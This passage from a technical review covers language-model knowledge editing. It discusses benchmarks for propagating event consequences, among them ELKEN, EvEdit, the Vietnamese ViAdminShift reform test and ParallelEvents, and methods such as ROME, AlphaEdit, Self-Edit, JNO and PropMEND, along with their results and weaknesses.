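$$f_{\text{edited}}(x) = \begin{cases} y_e & \text{if } x \in F_e \cup T_e \\ f_{\text{original}}(x) & \text{if } x \in O_e \end{cases}$$

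*F*ₑ contains the factual questions whose answers the event changes, and *T*ₑ contains questions about trends the event makes likely. Together they form the edit scope. *O*ₑ contains the questions the event does not affect, and *y*ₑ is the expected new answer.

### From a transfer to a list of questions

To test this, Peng and colleagues built ELKEN, a collection of 1,515 invented events, 841 of which come with factual questions. They first wrote a template for each of 16 types of event that tend to change facts, such as marriages, deaths, election wins and company takeovers. The template for player transfers is "[Player A] transferred to [Club B]".

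They then listed the subjects directly involved, which for a transfer are the player, the new club and the old club. For each subject, three of the researchers went through 81 common Wikidata relations and picked those the event would definitely change. For Messi's move to Milan, this gives triples such as the following.

| Subject | Relation | Answer after the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Messi | club | Inter Milan |
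| Messi | league | Serie A |
| Messi | coach | Inter Milan's coach |
| Messi | city of residence | Milan |
| Messi | country of residence | Italy |
| Messi | shirt number | unknown |
| Inter Miami | captain | unknown |

A program fills the templates with well-known entities from Wikidata and turns each triple into a question. The researchers removed absurd combinations, such as the transfer of a dead player, and had GPT-3.5 rewrite each event as a short news item.

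The relations that nobody picked supply the unaffected questions. For each event, the program samples five triples about the same subjects, such as Messi's place of birth. These are fairly demanding tests of locality, because ROME and similar methods do most of their damage to other facts about the edited subject. But they can't reveal damage to anyone outside the event, such as a former teammate in Miami. ELKEN has 3,142 factual questions within the edit scope and 3,307 outside it. (The text of the paper swaps these totals, but its table and later counts agree on them.)

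Some of ELKEN's labels, such as Messi's new residence, are less certain than the researchers' own rule requires. The same is true of the election template, which moves every winner's residence to the capital. "I don't know" is a defensible answer to the question of where Messi now lives, but ELKEN counts it as an error.

Peng and colleagues also ask about likely trends. After the Messi transfer, the model should predict that Inter Milan's ticket revenue will rise, because a famous player draws crowds. Transfers and marriages have fairly limited wider effects, so GPT-3.5 was used to generate another 674 events on topics such as energy, health and fashion, along with the trend questions, each with three possible answers. Human annotators checked every question in the test set and accepted an answer if they thought the trend more than 50 percent likely, so the test does not distinguish a near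 certainty from a slight tendency.

### Scoring an event as a whole

ELKEN has two scores for accuracy. Let *c*(*x*) be 1 if the edited model answers question *x* correctly and 0 if it does not. Over a set *E* of events, the scores for factual questions are

$$\text{question-level} = \frac{\sum_{e \in E}\sum_{x \in F_e} c(x)}{\sum_{e \in E}|F_e|}, \qquad \text{edit-level} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E}\;\prod_{x \in F_e} c(x)$$

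The product is 1 only if every answer about the event is right. Suppose a model answers six of the seven questions in the table correctly but still names Messi as captain of Inter Miami. It gets 6/7 on the first measure and 0 on the second.

Edit-level scoring is the better measure of consistency across entities. To pass, a model must give answers about the player, his new club and his old club that fit together, whereas a model with a high question-level score can still contradict itself on nearly every event. But edit-level scoring doesn't measure consistency alone. A model that gives all the old answers is perfectly consistent but fails. A model can also pass while changing Messi's birthplace, because the product leaves out questions the transfer doesn't affect.

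### Results from 2024

Peng and colleagues tested six models, the strongest of which was a November 2023 version of GPT-4. They did not try ROME or similar weight edits, which they considered unsuitable for events. The table gives some of their results for factual questions, in percent.

| Model and method | Questions right | Events entirely right | Unaffected answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
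| GPT-4, event in the prompt | 73.5 | 39.0 | 56.9 |
| GPT-4, SERAC | 31.4 | 9.7 | 80.6 |
| Mistral 7B, event in the prompt | 64.5 | 26.6 | 39.8 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on the events | 4.1 | 0.2 | 66.8 |
| GPT-J, event in the prompt | 49.9 | 17.1 | 29.1 |

GPT-4 with the event in its prompt did best, but it answered every factual question correctly for only 39 percent of events. The figure falls to 29 percent if its answers to the trend questions, which GPT-4 graded for quality, also have to be right.

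Most of the drop from 73.5 to 39 percent arises because GPT-4 must answer every question about an event correctly, so the drop is weak evidence that models struggle to keep several entities consistent. An event in ELKEN has about 3.7 factual questions on average. If GPT-4's errors fell at random, it would get everything right for roughly 0.735^3.7 of the events, or 32 percent. Its actual score is slightly higher, so its errors cluster in some events more than chance would predict. A user who relies on the model for a full account of an event will still meet an error more often than not.

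SERAC did much worse because its classifier, which decides whether a stored event applies, was right only 69 percent of the time on factual questions. The question "Which club does Messi play for?" is easy to connect with a report of his transfer, but the captaincy question is harder because it does not mention him. When the researchers replaced the classifier with a search for the best-matching event, GPT-4 got 68.7 percent of the questions right, close to its score when they supplied the correct event.

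In-context edits have surprisingly poor locality. With the event in its prompt, GPT-4 changed 43 percent of its answers to questions that the event did not affect. Some of these changes may be trivial, because the evaluation used exact match, which treats "USA" and "United States" as different answers. But with SERAC, GPT-4 changed only 19 percent of its answers under the same rule, so differences in wording probably don't explain all of the changes.

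#### Questions with no known answer

The right answer is "unknown" for 797 of the 2,171 factual questions in the test set. GPT-4 got 63.6 percent of these right and 79.9 percent of the questions with a named answer. For GPT-J, the figures were 28.2 and 63.9 percent. The models were therefore worse at dropping an old fact than at replacing it.

GPT-3.5 was the exception, scoring 67.8 percent on "unknown" questions and 60 percent on the others. The prompt told every model to answer "unknown" if it did not know, and GPT-3.5 seems to have done so too readily, so its higher score on "unknown" questions probably does not reflect better judgment. On questions that required background knowledge, it was right only 23.3 percent of the time, although it could recall 82.2 percent of the facts it needed.

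Peng and colleagues marked 393 questions as needing background knowledge, like the one about Messi's new league. GPT-4 recalled 95.7 percent of the necessary facts when asked directly but answered only 62 percent of these questions correctly, compared with 79.5 percent of the questions that needed no background knowledge. Missing knowledge therefore explains few of its errors. Peng and colleagues conclude that the model fails to identify these questions as affected by the event. Doubtful labels may also account for some of the gap, since residence questions depend on knowing where the new club is too.

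#### Trend questions

Both models scored much higher on the trend questions, where GPT-4 chose the right option 89.3 percent of the time and GPT-3.5 91.6 percent. GPT-3.5's small lead over a stronger model is a reason to distrust the comparison, because GPT-3.5 wrote both the questions and the answers. Human checkers removed wrong answers, but this didn't remove any patterns of phrasing or reasoning that GPT-3.5 had introduced. When the models wrote free answers and GPT-4 graded them from 1 to 5, GPT-3.5 got full marks for comprehensiveness only 22.7 percent of the time, compared with 76.8 percent for GPT-4. In a sample of 120 answers, GPT-4's grades correlated well with a human's but were a little higher.

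### Weight edits need the event in pieces

In 2026, Ren and colleagues repeated the factual part of ELKEN using the weight edits the original study left out. They reasonably dropped the trend questions, because trends depend on many things besides the event.

ROME and AlphaEdit need a subject, a prompt and a short new answer, so they cannot take a news item as input. The researchers had GPT-4o break each event into triples, then made one edit per triple, in sequence. In one example from their instructions, Paul Wight founds NexGen Technologies in Bergen and appoints Martin Allen as its chief executive. This event becomes two edits, one stating that Wight founded the company and the other that Allen runs it. The sample answer leaves out Bergen, so some information can be lost before editing begins.

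The instructions also limit the facts to those stated in the event description. For the Messi transfer, this would yield his new club and perhaps his departure from the old one, but not Serie A or the vacant captaincy. The edited model still has to infer those from its changed weights.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from 2024. The first two columns of results are for one event at a time, and the last two are for all the events in sequence.

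| Method | Affected, one event | Unaffected, one event | Affected, all events | Unaffected, all events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 7.1 | 56.7 | 7.1 | 56.7 |
| ROME | 17.4 | 23.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 14.6 | 40.6 | 14.2 | 20.0 |
| WISE | 4.7 | 33.5 | 6.0 | 47.9 |
| SCR | 43.6 | 52.6 | 53.0 | 50.9 |

ROME gained about 10 points on the affected questions but lost more than half of the correct answers on the unaffected ones, and it broke the model when used to write every event. The model still worked after AlphaEdit wrote the full sequence, but it lost about two-thirds of its correct answers to unaffected questions. SCR (Selective Contextual Reasoning) instead stores the events as text and retrieves the relevant one for each question. After one event, the small reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B answered 14 percent of the affected questions correctly with AlphaEdit and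 51 percent with SCR.

Ren and colleagues attribute the poor results to weight edits' limited ability to capture relations between entities. They may well be right, but this comparison can't establish it, because SCR received the original text of the event while the weight edits received only the information kept in the conversion to triples. Giving SCR the same triples would show how much of the gap comes from the conversion. It is also unclear why SCR did better with every event in its store than with one, since more stored events should make the search harder.

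AlphaEdit answers about one in seven affected questions correctly, so it is unlikely to get many events entirely right, but the results do not include an edit-level score.

### Training on self-written questions

Liu and colleagues, who introduced deduction anchors, also built a benchmark called EvEdit by adding event descriptions to existing edits that replace true facts with false ones. They started from CounterFact, a collection of 21,918 such edits that Meng and colleagues had made to test ROME. They used GPT-3.5 to remove about 7,000 edits that no future event could bring about, such as changes to permanent facts. For each of the remaining 15,157, they had GPT-3.5 write a short description of an event that would make the new fact true.

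In one example, the musician Toko Yasuda was a professional violinist until 2023, discovered a passion for the piano in 2024 and is preparing a solo piano concert for 2025. The edit includes her time as a violinist because her past would be unclear if only her instrument were replaced.

EvEdit tests methods on 500 events, with five questions about each. One of the five can't be answered from the event description, such as how many hours a day Yasuda practices, and the model should reply that it doesn't know. In the published example, the description contains the answers to the other four, such as when she discovered the piano. EvEdit therefore mostly tests whether a model has learned what the event description states. ELKEN is a much better test of whether the model can work out consequences for other people or organizations.

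Their own method, *Self-Edit*, has the model prepare its own training data before the edit:

1. The model writes questions about the event.
2. It answers them with the event in its prompt, and replies "I don't know" where the event does not settle the matter.
3. The researchers fine-tune it, without the event in the prompt, to respond to each question by reciting the event and then giving the answer.

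Reciting the event puts the relevant facts into the text before the model answers, as written reasoning does. The researchers removed the recited event and scored only the answer.

The method depends on the quality of the model's own answers, and the published example contains an error. The model generates a question about how long Yasuda played the violin professionally and answers "10 years", a figure that is not in the event. Fine-tuning would then teach the model this invented detail along with the real edit.

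The table shows consistency scores on the answerable questions for Llama 2 7B Chat, a 2023 model. A separate evaluation model scores how well each answer agrees with the event, with a maximum score of 1.

| Method | 1 event | 10 events | 59 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.347 | 0.349 | 0.345 |
| ROME | 0.344 | 0.336 | not tested |
| Fine-tuning on the descriptions | not reported | not reported | 0.347 |
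| Events in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.662 | 0.495 |
| Self-Edit | 0.523 | 0.519 | 0.523 |

The unedited model scores about 0.35, so a score near that level means no measurable benefit. ROME, working from triples, scored about the same even with one event. It also damaged the model's writing. After an edit that moved a band from Birmingham to Philadelphia, the model repeated the phrase "UK-based Birmingham" 38 times.

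In-context editing was clearly the best method for a single event, but it got worse as the prompt filled up. The test stopped at 59 event descriptions because no more fit in Llama 2's context window. Later models can take far longer prompts, so the limit and the rate of decline may not apply to them.

Self-Edit's scores appear steady across different numbers of events because the researchers trained the model on 100 events and then tested it on subsets of different sizes. Even the score for one event comes from a model edited with all 100. The result is best read as Self-Edit reaching about 0.52 with 100 events, slightly more than in-context editing achieved with 59. On text completion, Self-Edit's lead at 59 events was larger, 0.502 against 0.426.

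Self-Edit did badly at recognizing questions that the event leaves open. In question answering, it said "I don't know" to 32 percent of them, and only 29.6 percent of its "I don't know" answers were correct. The resulting F1, the harmonic mean of those two figures, was 0.308. On text completion, it was 0.269. Since one question in five is undecidable, a model that answered "I don't know" to everything would have a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 1, which gives

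$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.2 \times 1}{0.2 + 1} \approx 0.33$$

So Self-Edit, which includes explicit training on when to decline, scored below a model that always declines.

### A real reform, from provinces down to wards

The events in ELKEN and EvEdit are invented, and people or GPT-3.5 decided what followed from them. Using a real event with official records avoids many of these judgments. On July 1, 2025, Vietnam merged 52 of its 63 provinces into 23 new ones, which left 34 in all. It also abolished its 696 districts and replaced its 10,035 wards, the lowest level of local government, with 3,321. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) contains 7,995 questions in Vietnamese based on this reform, with answers from the government's conversion table.

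They looked for models that had learned of the reform in training, rather than editing it in, and tested whether those models applied it to individual wards. For example, the province of Bình Dương is now part of Ho Chi Minh City, so every ward in Bình Dương is too. A model can work this out if it knows about the merger and the ward's old province.

The design separates outdated answers from other errors in two ways. Most questions whose answer changed include the old answer, so the researchers can distinguish a model that gives the former province from one that names a random place. They also crossed two features, whether a ward's province merged and whether the ward itself changed, and used places the reform didn't change as controls.

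Phan and Nguyen tested 67 models, including several current ones. A model passed their test for knowledge of the reform if it gave the new province for at least half of 80 wards when the question mentioned the 2025 reorganization. At least 20 models passed. Only one of the 26 models they ran on their own hardware passed, and the other 25 seldom gave a new province however the question was phrased.

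Most of the 20 models did not apply their knowledge of the mergers to old addresses. On plain questions about these addresses, 14 of the models gave only the new province for at most 11 percent of the wards. OpenAI's GPT-6 was one of the 14, although it correctly named the successor of each of the 29 provinces that had merged into a province with a different name. For example, it would place Bình Dương in Ho Chi Minh City but place a ward of Bình Dương in Bình Dương.

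The models could make the inference when something prompted them to, even though this looks like a failure of propagation. Eight reached 100 percent when the question mentioned the reform, and six did so when it only began with a recent date. Asking which province Bình Dương itself belongs to is probably also a hint, because the question makes little sense unless something has happened to Bình Dương. Many models seem to store both the old and new provincial maps and use the old one unless the question points to the present.

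Some of the old answers may be reasonable, because a question that names an abolished district could be asking about the old system. Phan and Nguyen therefore tested post-reform ward names that had also existed before the reform. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave only the old province for 82 percent of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 gave the new province first for 85 to 93 percent, so their old answers to the earlier questions were probably a response to the wording. A model that gives the pre-reform answer for an old address isn't obviously wrong, though it should mention the change.

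The position of the date also mattered. When reasoning was off and the system prompt stated today's date, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province for 68 to 100 percent of the wards. When reasoning was on and the question itself included an "as of" date, seven of eight models never gave only the old province. The researchers chose these follow-up experiments after seeing the main results and ran each one once on 80 wards, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the direction of the effect.

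Mentioning the reform also led two Chinese models, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3, to place wards whose province had *not* changed in a neighboring province, which lowered their scores on those questions by 18 to 21 points. Some models that did not know about the reform improved by 19 to 43 points when the question mentioned it, apparently by guessing a plausible merger partner. A high score after such a hint therefore partly reflects how readily a model assumes change.

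The models gave the right new ward much less often than the right new province. When the question mentioned the reform, Claude Opus 5.5 gave the right new ward 65 percent of the time, Fable 5.1 46 percent and GPT-6 40 percent. Four other models, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, gave the right new province for 68 to 84 percent of the wards but the right new ward for at most 4 percent. The ward scores show how much detail about the event a model learned in training, not how well it infers, because separate resolutions set the new wards and nobody could deduce their names from the provincial mergers.

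The crossed design shows the same pattern in models that did not know about the reform. Seven small models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, answered 73 to 91 percent of questions correctly when neither the province nor the ward had changed. When both had changed, they answered at most 1 percent correctly, and about nine in ten of their answers described the old system.

Giving these small models a passage from after the reform raised their overall accuracy to between 71 and 98 percent. But when the prompt contained both old and new passages, 14 to 30 percent of their answers were outdated, and adding the date of each passage helped by at most four points. Five models with prior knowledge of the reform gave outdated answers at most 5 percent of the time, but they were also mostly larger or from different companies, so prior knowledge may not explain the difference. For 79 percent of the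 questions, the new passage was clean text generated from the tables, and real documents would probably cause more errors.

### Invented events from the 2030s

The Vietnamese reform will become a weaker test as more models learn its details. Zheng and colleagues avoid this problem with ParallelEvents, a collection of 41 invented future events. They describe each event as a graph with three kinds of link. For instance, a typhoon named Kael has attributes such as a wind speed of 130 knots, relations such as its location in Japan, and a causal link to floods in Okinawa.

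Single-hop questions require one fact, and multi-hop questions require chaining about three on average. Much like ELKEN's trend questions, causal questions are about consequences that the graph doesn't record, such as an event's possible effect on an economy. An answer to a causal question counts as correct if it includes at least one relevant cause and the right direction of change.

The main experiment used three small open-weight models, 542 facts about 29 events and 1,314 questions. Among existing methods, stating the facts in the prompt worked best, averaging 63 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, 58 percent for Olmo 3 7B and 54 percent for Gemma 3 4B. These methods answered 91 percent of single-hop questions correctly but only 33 percent of causal ones. Retrieval methods such as MeLLo and GWalk averaged 17 percent and declined to answer 73 percent of the time.

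Zheng and colleagues then tried their own training method, Synapse. GPT-4.1 writes 6 to 15 news articles about each event, covering the facts, the consequences and people's opinions, and the model trains on these first. It then trains on pairs of answers to questions about the events. The preferred answer includes reasoning that leads to the new fact, while the rejected one is outdated, invented or an unnecessary refusal. Other pairs train the model to decline when the information is missing.

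Synapse scored 74 percent on Llama, 65 percent on Olmo and 79 percent on Gemma, with its largest gains on causal questions. Fine-tuning on the same articles and preferred answers did not outperform the prompt, so the extra text alone does not explain the result. The training against refusals probably explains a good part of it, because the in-context methods had declined to answer 44 percent of the causal questions, and ParallelEvents gives no credit for caution about the outcome of an event in 2034.

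On single-hop questions, Synapse did worse than the in-context method, mainly because the trained models did not retain exact numbers. About 64 percent of the cases that only the in-context method got right involved a figure such as a wind speed. Supplying ten retrieved facts along with the trained weights removed this weakness. The combination makes sense for a detailed event, since the weights can hold the general course of what happened and the retrieved text can supply the figures.

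When the number of facts grew from 542 to 1,536, causal accuracy fell by 1.2 percent for Synapse and by about 10 percent for the other methods. Like the Vietnamese study, this one scores each question separately. GPT-4's 39 percent on ELKEN is therefore still the clearest measurement of how often a model gets a whole event right, though GPT-4 is now three years old.

Training only on the events damaged other abilities. Llama's score on IFBench, a test of following instructions, fell from 23 to 14 percent, and the share of unanswerable questions about the invented future that it correctly declined to answer fell from 81 to 69 percent. Mixing in an equal amount of general training data brought both scores back to slightly above their original levels. The repair was less complete for Olmo, which correctly declined 77 percent of the unanswerable questions before training and 66 percent after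 training with the general data.

Zheng and colleagues also tested Synapse on 100 false edits from the corrected MQuAKE collection. The trained Llama model answered 77 percent of new questions about the edits correctly, compared with 33 percent for GWalk. But its accuracy on questions whose answers should not have changed was only 10 percent when the training data contained only edited facts. Adding examples of unchanged facts raised that to 52 percent, still below GWalk's 67 percent.

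## Writing the connected facts into the weights together

Editing one fact in a model's weights seldom changes the facts that depend on it, so several research groups have tried to write those facts into the model too. Their methods write different facts together or train the model on their consequences, whereas redundant editing put copies of one fact into several layers. For an edit that moves Messi to Milan, they would also teach the model that he now plays in Serie A and works in Milan, while trying to keep his birthplace unchanged.

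### Finding the facts to write

Most of these methods need a list of the affected facts. Huang and colleagues built theirs with ChainEdit, a 2025 procedure that finds rules in Wikidata and keeps those that a language model also identifies as logical patterns. Under one rule, when a country's president changes, the new president's spouse becomes first lady, and a language model fills in the name. To list the facts that must stay the same, they prompted for relations that share the subject but don't depend on the edit, such as a country's capital and currency.

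A language model then checked the lists for 200 RippleEdits edits, looking at up to three facts of each kind. It found no errors or conflicts in 92.5 percent of the lists. This check measures whether the listed facts are right, but not how many affected facts are missing, which matters just as much for propagation.

Ni, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Event-Driven Cascading Updates for Knowledge Graph Consistency Restoration*, present a framework for finding the full set of triples in a knowledge graph that need to change after an event, including triples several hops away. The framework scores which triples need to change, using a language model to add background knowledge about the event. It then applies conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses cases with known answers to set a cutoff, so that the error rate on similar new cases stays below a chosen level. The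 guarantee covers the whole cascade of updates and accounts for dependence between updates several hops apart.

The framework repairs the graph, not a language model. Someone would still have to write the resulting list into a model, and a guarantee about the list does not cover the edited model's answers. Conformal prediction also requires new events to resemble the ones used to set the cutoff. That seems doubtful for an event like the Vietnamese reform, which abolished a whole level of government.

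### Why edits to one subject disturb each other

Many facts on such a list share a subject, which causes problems for ROME and related methods. In *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025) built the S2RKE benchmark to study this. S2RKE has 4,503 subjects and averages 4.9 facts per subject, compared with 1.1 in CounterFact. The team edited GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 2 7B with six methods and compared edits to one subject with the same number of edits to different subjects.

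ROME, MEMIT and PMET, a method closely related to MEMIT, did much worse when the edits shared a subject. Fine-tuning, MEND and Knowledge Neurons showed little difference, but their edits succeeded less often even when the subjects differed, so their scores had less room to fall.

ROME's formula explains the interference. Words that come after the subject's name can't affect its key, so an edit to Messi's club and an edit to his residence have nearly the same key, *k*. Suppose that the first edit stores the value *v*₁, so that *W*₁*k* = *v*₁. A second edit with the value *v*₂ then gives

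$$W_2 k = W_1 k + (v_2 - W_1 k)\,\frac{(C^{-1}k)^{\top}k}{(C^{-1}k)^{\top}k} = v_2$$

The second value replaces the first. The model may still name the right club, because the search for *v*₂ starts from the value already stored, but ROME's objective doesn't require it to. Making both edits at once doesn't solve the problem. MEMIT chooses weights that minimize the squared error over all the edits. If two edits have the same key, and we ignore the term that protects old facts, the error is smallest when the stored value is the average (*v*₁ + *v*₂)/2, which may produce neither answer.

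Duan and colleagues measured this with MEMIT on GPT-J. When two edits shared a subject, the cosine similarity of their keys was close to 1, and the first edit succeeded much less often than when the subjects differed. The formula makes their explanation convincing, although they did not alter the keys to see whether the interference went away.

The overlap is even greater when facts share both a subject and a relation. For example, the Roman Empire extended into Europe and Asia, and an edit that replaces Europe with Africa may replace Asia too. In *SetKE*, Wei, Yu and colleagues compared such facts with ordinary ones from CounterFact. ROME's success rate on the edits themselves fell from 99.6 percent for ordinary facts to 74.3 percent for overlapping ones, and MEMIT's fell from 94.2 to 70.1 percent. To edit the whole set of objects together, SetKE finds the best one-to-one matching between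 the intended answers and the model's current answers, and optimizes all the pairs at once. Wei and colleagues report that it outperforms earlier methods on overlapping facts.

### Choosing all the new values jointly

Huang and colleagues' method, Joint Neighborhood Optimization (JNO), chooses the values for the edited fact and all its listed consequences together, before changing any weights. It responds to two pressures they found when comparing existing methods.

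Changing connected facts together can require a large change to the weights when their keys are close but their values are far apart. If a matrix maps key *k*₁ to value *v*₁ and *k*₂ to *v*₂, it must also map the difference between the keys to the difference between the values. When the keys are 0.1 apart and the values are 5 apart, the matrix has to stretch that difference fifty times. An edit also affects facts that should stay the same if their keys point in nearly the same direction as an edited key.

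JNO searches for the values *v*ᵢ that minimize

$$\sum_i -\log P(o'_i \mid v_i) \;+\; \alpha\sum_i (1+d_i)\,\|v_i - Wk_i\|^2 \;+\; \beta\sum_{i<j} \frac{\|v_i - v_j\|^2}{\|k_i-k_j\|^2+\epsilon}$$

The first term is small when each value leads to the right new object, *o*′ᵢ. The second keeps each value close to the one already stored, *Wk*ᵢ. This penalty grows with *d*ᵢ, the highest absolute cosine similarity between the fact's key and any protected fact's key, so it is heavier where leakage is likely. The third term pulls values together when their keys are close. α and β set the balance between the terms, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero.

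The third term strongly pushes facts about the same subject toward a single shared value. In effect, JNO searches for one representation of Messi from which later layers can get Inter Milan, Serie A or Milan, depending on the question.

Before writing anything, JNO checks whether the chosen values produce the right answers. It abandons the edit if the main fact or more than one of the listed consequences fails this check. A fact fails when its new object gets an average probability below about 25 percent per token. On Llama 3 8B, the check stopped 31 of 839 edits. JNO writes the remaining edits with AlphaEdit's update rule.

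The table gives the percentage of correct answers on RippleEdits for Llama 3 8B. The second column shows the best score on each criterion among nine earlier methods, all given the same lists of facts.

| Criterion | Best earlier method | JNO without the gate | JNO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edited fact itself | 99.2 | 98.9 | 96.2 |
| Logical generalization | 63.1 | 66.4 | 72.1 |
| Two-hop composition | 49.3 | 52.5 | 58.2 |
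| Subject aliasing | 68.5 | 67.7 | 73.3 |
| Relation specificity | 58.7 | 66.5 | 72.4 |
| Preservation | 49.7 | 57.2 | 63.8 |

The abstract's gain of "at least 7.0%" is relative. On aliasing, where the gain is smallest, it amounts to 4.8 percentage points.

The gate stopped fewer than 4 percent of the edits but raised logical generalization by almost six points, even though the scores still include the questions about the stopped edits. This is probably because all the edits accumulate in one model, so a bad edit can damage those made before and after it. Adding a similar gate to the earlier methods improved them too, but JNO still performed better.

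A more informative comparison held the list of facts constant. When a MEMIT-style update wrote only the main edit, the model scored 58.5 percent on logical generalization and 43.8 percent on relation specificity. Adding the listed facts as ordinary extra edits raised these scores only to 61.6 and 46.5. Choosing the values jointly for the same facts raised them to 69.7 and 69.2. So most of JNO's advantage comes from how it writes the facts rather than from including them.

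It is less clear whether the edited model infers anything. Huang and colleagues did not use the test questions to build their lists, but their rules cover the same kinds of relation as RippleEdits, so a fact that JNO writes may also be the answer to a test question. They acknowledge that no finite list can guarantee the right answer for a fact outside it, and suggest holding out some affected facts as a stronger test.

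Their experiment on MQuAKE comes closer to this. They wrote all the edited facts in a chain into the weights and held out the multi-hop questions for testing. JNO scored 37 percent overall, compared with 34 percent for the best earlier method, but only 25 percent on four-hop questions. To pass, a model only has to assign the new answer a higher probability than the old one, so after most of these edits the old answer was still more likely.

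### Training on consequences

Other methods fine-tune the model on text that spells out what follows from a fact. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, have the model write this text itself, much as Self-Edit does for events. Deductive Closure Training works in three steps:

1. Given a seed statement, such as the false claim that country music originated in the United Kingdom, the model writes statements that follow from it and others that contradict it. One consequence is that country music and the steam train come from the same country.
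2. The model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and a search finds the most probable set of true and false labels that is logically consistent.
3. The researchers fine-tune the model on the statements labeled true.

Suppose the model gives a seed a 0.6 probability of being true, one of its consequences 0.2 and a statement that contradicts it 0.7. If the seed is true, the consequence must be true and the contradicting statement false. This combination has a probability of 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.036. If the seed is false, the most probable combination is that the consequence is also false and the contradicting statement is true, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.224. The procedure therefore rejects the seed, even though the model gave it a 0.6 probability on its own.

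The method helps find a model's own mistakes. With no outside data, it raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy on CREAK, a set of true and false claims about well-known entities, from 71.7 to 83.5 percent. Without the consistency step, accuracy rose only to 77.5 percent.

To make an edit, the researchers fix the seed as true, so the second step only discards generated statements that don't fit it. The model's judgment of what follows from the seed replaces an explicit deduction anchor. Akyürek and colleagues report gains of 3 to 26 percent across CREAK, MQuAKE and a test of reversed facts when the seeds come from outside the model.

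The approach makes sense because models combine facts better when one of them is in the prompt, and training can then store the conclusions. But a model trained on the sentence "Messi plays in Serie A" doesn't have to infer his league from his club.

#### Thousands of documents about one fact

Slocum and colleagues apply the same idea on a much larger scale, using synthetic documents. For each of 24 false facts, they start with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the fact is true. It includes background, supporting arguments and possible consequences. For example, if the false fact is that gravity follows an inverse cube law, the description can specify whether the Earth's year has a different length. The description thus serves the same purpose as a deduction anchor. Another language model then comes up with document types and ideas for each type, writes the documents and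 revises them.

The trained models applied the new facts in contexts quite different from those where they had learned them. One false fact was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The tests of this fact included writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for a commercial kitchen and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast its ovens wear out. The false law of gravity changed a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

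Unlike most of the edits to Baichuan, these facts also carried over to questions in other languages (Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean), although all the documents were in English.

Variety in the documents mattered most for getting models to use the fact in indirect questions. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but changed how many different prompts produced them. Models trained only on paraphrases of the original description did about as well on direct questions but much worse on indirect questions. Varied documents may help because they train many of the related facts directly, so the change doesn't have to spread through the shared gradients that GradSim measures.

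This also makes it hard to treat the results as evidence of inference. One false fact is that traders unconsciously favor prices that match Fibonacci ratios. Its description already states that high-frequency trading firms build this effect into their algorithms. One of the test tasks is to improve such an algorithm, and it mentions that traders seem to cluster around certain percentage levels. The estimate about distant planets is more impressive because it is much further from the original claim. A fair test of inference would remove every document that mentions the consequence being tested, then train the model on the rest.

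Some failures with facts that contradict basic knowledge were only partial. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. The probability that the model gave to the false answer before training accounted for about 60 percent of the variation in success between facts on most of the tests. Warning at the top of every document that its content was false made little difference for the more plausible facts.

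AlphaEdit did poorly in the same study partly because of the format it requires. The researchers had to break each description into single-sentence edits, many with long phrases in place of a simple subject and object. These edits would also tend to share subjects, and Duan and colleagues found that with this family of methods, edits that share a subject interfere with each other. Using more rewrites of each claim did not consistently help.

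### An editor trained to propagate

Methods that write or train on consequences need someone to produce those consequences for every new edit. A learned editor could avoid this by learning from many examples how to change the weights so that the consequences follow. MEND does not do this, because its training checks only whether the edited model can answer rewordings of the same question. *PropMEND* (Liu, Durrett and Choi, 2025) changed the training to check the consequences.

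Each training step begins with a fact in plain text, such as "Keir Starmer was elected prime minister of the UK." As in MEND, an auxiliary network turns the gradient for that sentence into a weight change. The edited model then has to answer questions that depend on the fact, such as the year in which the prime minister was born. Training adjusts the auxiliary network, with parameters φ, to minimize

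$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\frac{c}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\log p_{\text{edited}}(a_i \mid q_i) \;+\; D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{original}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{edited}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is small when the edited model gives the right answers *a*ᵢ to the *P* dependent questions *q*ᵢ. The second is small when the edit leaves the model's response to an unrelated question *x* unchanged. The constant *c* sets the balance between the two terms. After this training, a new edit needs only the sentence that states the fact.

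Liu and colleagues first tested PropMEND on RippleEdits with Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from 2024. They noticed that 1,373 of the 2,959 questions that test whether an edit has taken hold or spread are easy to answer by copying, because the answer appears word for word in the edit. After ordinary training on the edit sentence, the model got 76 percent of these right but only 8 percent of the others, compared with 9 percent for the unedited model. On those harder questions, MEMIT scored 13 percent, while PropMEND and stating the fact in the prompt both scored 22 percent. All these scores are low partly because the small model often lacked the connecting fact.

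They therefore built a second test from entities that models know well. Each case describes an invented person or company. For example, Adam Jacobson was born in the United States, spent his adult life in South Korea and retired to China, and the model has to name the currency of his birth country. The researchers kept some real entities and some relations out of the auxiliary network's training, so this is the clearest test of how well any of these methods handles consequences unlike those in its training data. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Qwen2.5 1.5B, a 2024 model.

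| Real entities and relations in the question | Unedited | Best other weight edit | PropMEND | PropMEND, scaled up | Fact in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both seen in training | 8.0 | 16.0 | 64.0 | 98.5 | 63.1 |
| New entities | 6.8 | 16.1 | 34.7 | 42.2 | 59.4 |
| New relations | 10.5 | 13.9 | 33.3 | 42.9 | 58.6 |
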